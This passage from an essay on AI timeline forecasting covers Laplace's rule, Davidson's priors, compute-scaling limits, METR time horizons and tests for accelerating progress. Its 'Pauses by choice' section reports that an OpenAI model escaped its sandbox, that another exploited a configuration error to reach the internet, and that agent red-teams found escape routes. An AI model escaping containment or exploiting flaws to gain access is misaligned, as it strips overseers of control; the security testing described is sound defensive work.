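From these he took a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, "perhaps higher". He thought that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a useful illustrated guide, mistakenly gives his best guess for *f* as 4%. That is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

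The table favours projects that succeeded, as do the lists of famous technologies that AI Impacts and Sempere used to study jumps. If nine out of ten comparable projects failed, the median of 75 years among the successes is far too short an estimate for such projects in general. Davidson tried to allow for this in his cautious figure, but nobody has counted the failures, so the size of the correction is a guess.

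### The forecast of 2021 and what has happened since

With years as trials, the best guess for *f* gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also counted effort in two other ways, by researchers' work and by computing power, which gave 8% and 15%. He gave each version an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, then took weight away from the versions that had most expected AGI to exist already. The combined forecast was:

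| AGI by | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

Epoch AI puts the same forecast at about 11% for 2050. The central figures work out to a yearly chance of about 0.5% before 2036 and 0.2% for the rest of the century. The yearly chance falls partly because failures accumulate, and partly because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow more slowly later.

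Several more years have since passed without AGI as Davidson defines it. He had calculated in advance that if there was still no AGI by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from having less time left, since the average yearly hazard up to 2036 falls only from 0.52% to 0.43%.

By contrast, computing power has probably grown faster than the 2021 forecast assumed. The central forecast assumed that by 2036 the most expensive training run would cost a billion dollars and computing would be 100 times cheaper. Such a run would use about 22,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. If the computing used in training runs has tripled every year, as 80,000 Hours estimates for AI computing in general, and continues to do so, it will reach that level in about 2029. Someone who thinks computing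 drives progress should therefore expect more trials in the next few years than the 2021 forecast did.

### One record, many answers

The estimates so far assume that we know what to count as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses an invented example to show how this choice can change the answer. A region has had no earthquake for ten years, and two seismologists use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. If we cut the decade into *N* equal pieces, the answer is (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the pieces shrink.

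Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If nothing has happened in a period of length *T*, the chance that nothing happens in a further period *t* is

1 / (1 + *t*/*T*).

For AGI, *T* is 70 years and *t* is one year, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 − 70/71, or 1 in 71. The result no longer depends on whether we count in years, months or days.

The estimate still depends on whether we measure effort in time. Suppose we instead measure it by the total computing power ever used on AI, and that this total quadruples in the coming year (an illustrative rate). Then *t* is three times *T*, and the same seventy years without success give a 1 − 1/4, or 75%, chance of AGI within the year.

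That can't be right, because the calculation would have given 75% in every earlier year of equally fast growth. The chance of ten such years passing without AGI would have been about one in a million. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the period ahead is much longer than the period observed, or when there is reason to expect a long wait. The first condition applies here, because the year ahead, measured in computing, is three times as long as all of history.

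If every unit of computing has the same chance of success, the earlier failures hardly count, because three quarters of all the computing done by the end of next year would be done next year. Davidson avoids this problem by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computing used for the largest training run. Going from 100 units to 101 then counts as much as going from a million to 1,010,000. This suits someone who has no idea whether AGI needs ten times the present effort or a billion times.

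For researchers, he also has an argument from economics. In a common model of research, the level of technology *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*,

where *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If *φ* is below 1, as the evidence on research productivity suggests, then in the long run *A* is proportional to a fixed power of all the work done so far. A 1% increase in total work therefore always improves technology by the same percentage. If each such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in work.

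The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he sets *f* for these trials so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which gives AI about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

He estimates that one doubling of total research is worth about five doublings of computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is equivalent to between five and six doublings of computing power.

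We can now see why this version stays calm. With these inputs, an *f* of 1/300 works as though AI had already failed through 27 tenfold increases in computing before 1956. From 1956 to 2020 there were almost 18 real ones, 11 from cheaper computing and nearly 7 from larger budgets. The chance that the next tenfold increase would produce AGI was therefore about 1 in 46. A year in which computing quadruples gets a little over half of that. (Davidson's 15% for 2036 is higher than this would suggest because he averages it with estimates based on the computing done by brains and by evolution, some of which start counting much later.)

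The next table compares the results for a single year, after 70 years of failure. The last two rows assume that computing quadruples every year from 2020.

| What counts as effort | Method | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Laplace | 1.4% |
| Years | Davidson, *f* = 1/300 | 0.27% |
| Percentage increases in research | Davidson, 11% growth | 0.5% |
| Percentage increases in computing | Davidson | 1.2% |
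| Total amount of computing | Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 75% |

Davidson calls *f* the most important input. That is true among the units he allows, because his range for *f* spans a factor of ten, while his three units differ by a factor of less than five. But he had already excluded the unit that would have had a much larger effect than anything else. Choosing between counting amounts and counting percentages changes the answer by a factor of about 60, and we can't tell from the years without AGI which is right.

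### Is research a lottery?

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same guide as posted on the forum LessWrong, called the whole approach worthless. The commenter argued that a lottery player who loses is exactly where she was before, whereas research builds on earlier research. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. The chance was zero for most of history, stayed low while people learned about electricity, and then rose steeply once the materials were good enough. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" or to give it a probability that determines the chance of success in all later ones.

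Another commenter replied that the light bulb is a perfect example of a lottery. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials for the filament before one worked, and he could have tried that one first. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the end of a much longer process. By then, the first patent for an incandescent bulb was about 40 years old, and the first research prototype was nearly 100. I think the critic is right about the history, since a constant chance describes Edison's search far better than the century of work before it.

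Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own yearly chance of success. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, so that only the timing changed. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chances after about 50 years were within a factor of two of those in the simple model.

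This answers the objection about the shape of the curve, but only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and there could be just one. Anyone who has used a recent AI model knows more than that. Davidson accepted in 2021 that his near-term figures were too high because they ignored how far the AI systems of the time were from AGI. Ignoring how close AI is to AGI could now make them too low, since his method treats a year in which AI learns to write software the same as a year in which it learns nothing, as long as neither produces AGI.

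### Gott's argument and the crowd of forecasters

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula without any lottery. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, the fraction of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it has lasted a time *T*, it will last at least a further *t* only if that fraction is below *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has a chance of 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This is Sevilla and Erdil's rule for an event that has never happened. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that it is also close to Laplace's rule, giving a chance of about 1/*N* for the next trial instead of 1/(*N* + 2).

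Gott's argument, applied to the 70-year wait for AGI, gives an even chance that the wait ends within another 70 years. The 95% range for the remaining wait runs from less than two years to more than 2,700, so the argument rules out very little.

The yearly chance is much higher if we pick a random forecaster instead of a random moment. A commenter on Davidson's 2021 post pointed out that late in the process, far more people wonder when AGI will arrive than did early on. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of all forecasting takes place in the last doubling. Assuming, for illustration, a doubling time of five years, a randomly chosen forecaster should expect a 50% chance of AGI within five years, or about 13% a year.

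This is the self-sampling assumption again, with forecasters as the reference class. MacAskill applied it to everyone who will ever live and concluded that we probably don't live at a special time, but applying it to forecasters suggests that we are close to the end of the period before AGI. The argument is also the 75% calculation with forecasters in place of computing power, and it has the same defect. If the number of forecasters had doubled every five years since 1956, the argument would have given a 13% chance of AGI in every one of those years, and the chance of getting through all 70 without AGI would have been about 1 in 16,000.

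If the growth continues until AGI arrives, most forecasters who reason this way will turn out to be right, because most of them live near the end. But the argument still misleads people in most years, and we want the chance for a particular year. Sempere also noted that if an early AGI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count that success, so a record without AGI may be weaker evidence that AGI is hard to build than it looks.

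The growth could also end in some other way. Interest in AI rose until about 1973 and again until the late 1980s. A forecaster at either peak who noticed how many others were working in the field would have been right to suspect that something was about to end, but both times it was the funding.

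## Is the chance per year highest while spending on computing grows fastest?

Lost funding could end the present boom too, and some forecasters think this makes the next few years special. They argue that companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on computing, so AGI is more likely to arrive in a year of fast-growing budgets than in a year after budgets level off. Unlike the estimates from 70 years without success, this argument starts from what makes AI systems improve. It has four premises:

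1. An AI system's abilities grow with the logarithm of the computing power that goes into training it, so each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement.
2. That computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, largely because companies spend more.
3. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long.
4. Nobody knows how many more tenfold increases AGI needs, so the next one is about as likely to be enough as any later one.

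If all four hold, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how much of the logarithmic scale that year covers. The years around 2026 cover far more of it than years in the late 2030s or 2040s will.

### Why repeating this decade would take until 2050

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimated the growth in computing power for training AI in *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. By 2026, a single site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have at least 400,000 chips, each about eight times as powerful. That is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that the computing power used in training runs has grown slightly faster, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

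Each year, chips provide only about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, that is just over a quarter of the growth in Nesov's figures, and larger budgets account for the rest. He estimated that the Abilene system cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If the trend continued, its successor in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which he thought borderline plausible. The one in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thought probably impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then.

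If budgets stop growing after 2028, computing grows only as fast as chips improve. The computing used to train AI systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. Each period contains 3.3 tenfold increases, or 0.55 a year in the first and 0.15 a year in the second. Under the fourth premise, which Davidson's trials in computing also assume, a year before 2028 has nearly four times the chance of a year between 2028 and 2050.

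### Gains that can happen only once

Several other sources of growth are also limited. According to Epoch AI, a frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. The total capacity of those chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, much more slowly than training runs were. If both trends continued, a single run would need all of them within five to seven years.

Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this increase in length. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

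Benjamin Todd, who wrote the essay on AGI by 2030 for 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about chip production. Production of AI chips has grown quickly partly by displacing phone chips, and AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can build factories, which in turn depends on ASML, the only company that makes the machines those factories need. Todd thinks ASML's output might limit growth in the number of chips to 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by about half each year. A ninefold increase, which takes two years at the present rate of tripling each year, would then take about five years.

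Reinforcement learning, the newest training method, also had a one-off advantage. It rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and it taught models to reason step by step. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that raising a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much computing for this training, or 100 times as much for letting the model think longer about each question. Companies could afford such inefficient training because it started at around 1% of the total cost. Ord estimated that they had increased the computing for it about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. The next millionfold increase would make all training about a million times as expensive.

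Ord was right that the cheap phase was ending, since 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training computing. But progress did not slow. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI had solved nearly the whole set by September 2026.

Nesov also questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do. He cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. In 2026, AI solved mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This is evidence against a low limit on what the training can achieve, though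 mathematics is where it should work best.

### The limits as they looked in 2026

Epoch AI examined whether electricity, data, chips or money would stop the growth before 2030, and concluded that none clearly would. By 2030 the largest training run would use about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power stations produce. Companies could spread the run over several sites and add solar panels, batteries or gas generators. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at their present level. Another tenfold increase would take that to 40%.

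Text is scarcer. The public stock of human writing is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and if current trends continue, a training run could use all of it before 2030. Nesov calculates that an efficient model trained on the $140 billion system of 2028 would ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects images, video and AI-written text to fill the gap. For problems with checkable answers, models can already produce their own training data, because a company can keep only the correct solutions.

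Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that chip production would allow by 2030. The range was wide, but even its low end matches the size expected if the trend continues. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that such spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

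Revenue matters most for the third premise, because Nesov assumed that AI would not become a transformative commercial success before the end of the decade. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. Revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. A $140 billion system would cost more than a year's revenue for the whole industry if revenue stopped growing now, but only about two months' revenue if it tripled in each of the next two years.

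So spending could keep growing fast for longer than Nesov expected, but not much longer. Suppose companies became willing to spend $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's yearly output, on a single training system. If the cost started at Abilene's level and grew 2.35-fold a year, as Nesov assumed, it would reach $10 trillion in about 2033. Commercial success on a scale no industry has ever had would therefore extend fast growth by about five years.

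Construction times may slow the growth in computing before a shortage of money does. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it, so investors who want to see results before they pay for the next stage must wait longer each time. This would delay a company's first trillion dollars' worth of computing from about 2030 to 2035. Spending growth up to autumn 2026 shows no such slowdown, but the longest delays apply to projects larger than any so far.

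### Chance per calendar year and hazard rate

In 2025 Nesov turned his argument into a forecast. He gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 to 2027, and a 30% chance of arriving by about 2030. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving between then and 2045, and a 20% chance of arriving later. We can express this forecast as the chance, as of 2025, that AGI arrives in a particular year, or as a hazard rate, which is the chance that it arrives in that year if it hasn't arrived before.

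| Years | Chance of arrival in the period | Average chance per calendar year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 10% | 3.3 points | 3.5% |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 6.7 points | 8.0% |
| 2031–2045 | 50% | 3.3 points | 8.0% |

The chance per calendar year doubles in 2028 and halves again after 2030, which looks like a special period of three years. The hazard rate rises in 2028 and then stays the same. To get the last figure, note that AGI has a 70% chance of not having arrived by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance of not having arrived by the end of 2045. The yearly hazard is therefore

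1 − (0.2/0.7)^(1/15) ≈ 8.0%.

The two measures differ because AGI may already have arrived by a later year, just as fewer boilers were left to break down each year.

Even the sudden halving after 2030 comes from averaging over 15 years. If the hazard is a constant 8%, the chance for a calendar year falls smoothly from 7.2% in 2028 to 6.1% in 2030, 5.6% in 2031 and 1.7% in 2045. A constant hazard also fits Nesov's median of about 2034, whereas spreading the 50% evenly over the 15 years would put the median in 2036.

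Which measure matters depends on when someone asks. Someone betting in 2025 on a single year for AGI to arrive should have picked one in the late 2020s. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, Nesov's forecast implies that the chance of it arriving in 2036 is as high as it was in 2029, so a government would have no reason to relax.

Keeping the hazard at 8% a year is odd for someone who expects computing to grow so much more slowly after 2030. In Nesov's forecast, the last tenfold increase in computing before the slowdown has a 22% chance of producing AGI if earlier ones haven't. If only computing mattered and later tenfold increases had the same chance, growth of 1.4-fold a year would reduce the hazard to 3.6%. The forecast assumes faster growth, a thousandfold between 2030 and 2045, but the hazard would still fall to 4.9%. Nesov kept it at 8% partly because the slower years would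 give people time for other kinds of work on AI. In his forecast, that work offsets nearly all of the slowdown's effect.

Todd does expect the hazard to fall. He says that if AI capable of contributing to AI research doesn't arrive before 2028 to 2032, the yearly chance of it "decreases substantially". Very roughly, he puts a 40% chance on transformative systems arriving within the next few years, 30% on their arriving later but before 2036, and 30% on everything else. If "the next few years" means 2027 to 2029, the chance per calendar year falls by more than 60%, from 13 percentage points to 5, while the hazard falls by less than a third, from 16% to 11%. Todd adds that his figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, which is more than enough to turn this fall into a rise.

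### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much progress would slow if computing grew more slowly. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

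In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training computing *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. A given percentage increase in this product always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, so

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*),

where *γ* is a constant. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need computing. If ideas get harder to find, the growth of *A* soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in computing for experiments. When both kinds of computing grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of computing. If one halves, so does the other.

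The model assumes that only computing limits research, not the number of researchers, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on existing chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues needed systems that differed in computing but not in algorithms, so they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models differ in size but share training methods. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks and estimated other horizons from scores on other tests. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, and 95% after correcting for models that used their computing inefficiently. The estimated *γ*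 is 0.45, so ten times the computing with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is good support for the first premise over about four tenfold increases. But it comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of that range. The test also can't show that algorithms depend on computing, because it holds algorithms constant by design.

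Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which computing grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slower period. If the gains from computing are levelling off, the delays grow, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate.

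These dates depend on the seven-month doubling time. If time horizons have been doubling every four months since 2024, as 80,000 Hours says, month-long tasks at an 80% success rate would arrive in 2028, too early for the slowdown to delay them much. Unless the growth of computing had sped up just as much, a faster trend would also mean that something else had improved the horizons, which would be a problem for the model.

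### Does progress have to follow computing?

Better algorithms are the most obvious way progress could stay fast after growth in computing slows. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If this continued regardless of how fast computing grew, then with Nesov's figures the combined gain from computing and algorithms would be 10.7-fold a year before the slowdown and 4.2-fold a year after it. On a logarithmic scale, progress would slow by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 instead of nearly four, which would remove most of what makes the period before the slowdown special.

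But researchers need computing to find better algorithms, and the most valuable algorithms have been those that let people use more of it. Epoch AI therefore expects computing and algorithms to advance together, though it calls this a key uncertainty. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if companies stopped adding computers and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If so, the effects of a slowdown in computing by 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, and the years with the highest chance would extend into the early 2030s. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further and argues there is a good chance that scarce computing wouldn't stop AI from speeding up its own improvement.

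A more basic objection to the fourth premise is that AGI may need a new idea, and new ideas may not come in proportion to computing. The inventors of the transformer, for example, needed only eight processors. Todd thinks that advances of this importance come about once every ten years. If AGI needs exactly one more, and such advances arrive at random at that rate regardless of spending, the hazard would be about 10% in both 2027 and 2040, and the growth of computing would not help us predict the year AGI arrives.

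The history of reasoning models suggests something in between. Training models to reason was a new method, but Epoch AI notes that it worked only once the models were large enough. Many researchers had also predicted that something like it would be necessary. Ideas of this kind depend on computing, but with a delay that is hard to predict. Epoch AI doesn't use its projections to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much more computing AGI needs or whether computing alone would be enough.

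The argument therefore supports the inputs claim better than the arrival claim. It gives good reasons to think that computing for AI is growing faster now than it will in the 2040s. It also implies that the chance per calendar year will probably peak within about a decade, but so would a constant hazard rate. Whether the hazard rate itself peaks depends on how much of the remaining progress has to come from more computing, and Nesov's and Todd's forecasts differ on this.

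### Pauses by choice

In 2026, OpenAI also stopped training for safety reasons unrelated to money or chips. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

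The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some of them reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before restarting training on 1 October.

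Eleven days are 3% of a year, so this pause hardly affects any forecast, but a longer one could. If every company stopped training for the whole of 2029, Nesov's forecast for that year would fall from 6.7 points to almost nothing. The lost probability would move to later years, and much of it might go to the first year after the pause. Chip factories and data centres would presumably keep running and growing during the pause, so companies would restart with far more computing than they had before.

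Such pauses may also become more likely as models become more capable, because both of OpenAI's pauses followed a model's escape. Companies or governments could then be most inclined to stop in the same years that computing grows fastest. Nesov allowed for this by assigning part of the 20% he left for after 2045 to a coordinated pause, which he thought would probably last if governments or companies could credibly establish one.

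## Has AI progress sped up, and could we tell?

An 11-day pause in training is far too short to show up in any measure of AI progress. Even a lasting change of pace is hard to see at first, because only a handful of models set records each year and every score contains errors. The best evidence suggests that the pace of progress on measurable tasks roughly doubled during 2024 and stayed at that level through the summer of 2026. This supports the claim that progress has sped up in the last few years, but gives no reason to single out 2026.

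### One score from many tests

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, stop being useful within a few years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one level of capability *C*, that each benchmark has one level of difficulty *D*, and that a model's score on a benchmark is

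score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 3 (invented values), GPT-4 would score 23% on it and GPT-5 would score 88%.

A computer then searches for the values that best match the study's 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. We can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power, so it doesn't build in a trend.

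Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. On the published index, which uses the same method with larger units, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year.

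A single score is much less precise than these rates suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent rate, that range equals about half a year of progress, so nobody could detect a burst of two or three months within it. Epoch AI also warns that scores before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the slower of the two rates depends partly on them.

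### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it measures AI in units of human working time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, mainly in software and related fields, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Where possible, METR times people doing a task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average that suits numbers of very different sizes). If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

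Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve on which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, for example, the model completes half of all 12-hour tasks and 80% of all 3-hour tasks.

To measure the pace of progress, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons. The result depends heavily on where the line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave these doubling times:

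| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two series agree well. Ho and colleagues converted their capability scores into time horizons using a formula they fitted to METR's figures. By that formula, their slower rate corresponds to a doubling time of 195 days and their faster one to 100 days. Because the formula was fitted to METR's figures, the match shows that the two series are consistent, but neither independently confirms the other.

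In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method that had exaggerated growth. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is at most 29 days of progress, so the mistake can't explain the speed-up.

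A more serious problem is that the best models can already do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. A model that can do almost all the tasks would get much the same results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March 2026, had a horizon of just under 12 hours. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, this falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

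The fitted curve can also give odd results near this limit. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of those failures as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper, which lowered the horizon.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many overestimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are.

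METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and Globaia reports that the best model had reached about 17 hours by April 2026. The series is therefore good evidence about 2024 and 2025 but can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

### One line or two?

To test for a trend break, we can fit one straight line to the data and then fit two lines that meet at whatever date works best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can imitate a single line by having the same slope. A fair test must therefore charge for the extra freedom. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

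BIC = *n* × ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* × ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of data points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors, and *k* is the number of values the computer may choose. A lower BIC is better. One line needs two values, a level and a slope. Two joined lines need four, because they add a second slope and the date of the break.

Suppose that 12 models have set records, and the squared errors add up to 60 with one line and 36 with two (invented figures). The second line lowers the first term by 12 × ln(60/36), or 6.1, and raises the penalty by 2 × ln(12), or 5.0. The two-line fit therefore scores 1.2 points better, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 1.8. With so few models, a break has to remove about a third of the squared error to match the score of a single line.

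Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a stricter test, which checks how well curves predict data that wasn't used to fit them. The test covers four series, which are the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked their predictions mainly over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

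On the first three, a single line from 2023 onwards did clearly worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size. Epoch AI has also estimated an acceleration of only 40% for METR's series alone.

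On WeirdML, a single trend line with no speed-up fit the data best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up. Even so, this result and the choice of measures limit how broadly we can claim that progress has sped up. The three series that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

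The date of the break is puzzling. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons seems to start in February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September. The break comes in April on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI has dated the break in METR's series to October.

Part of the answer may be that two joined lines can't show a jump. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then rose by 15 points a year. If we extend the faster line backwards, it meets the slower one about five months before the jump, in April. But the jump can't be the whole explanation, because progress had apparently begun to speed up before the first reasoning models came out. In Ho and colleagues' scores, Claude 3 Opus was only 0.07 units ahead of GPT-4, which was a year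 older. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training of this kind, added another 0.14 units within four months, by June 2024.

### How soon could we detect a doubling?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a speed-up by simulating data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. They generated benchmark scores with random noise, estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, and fitted two joined lines to the capabilities of the best models. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

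When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling in pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold increase in pace was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

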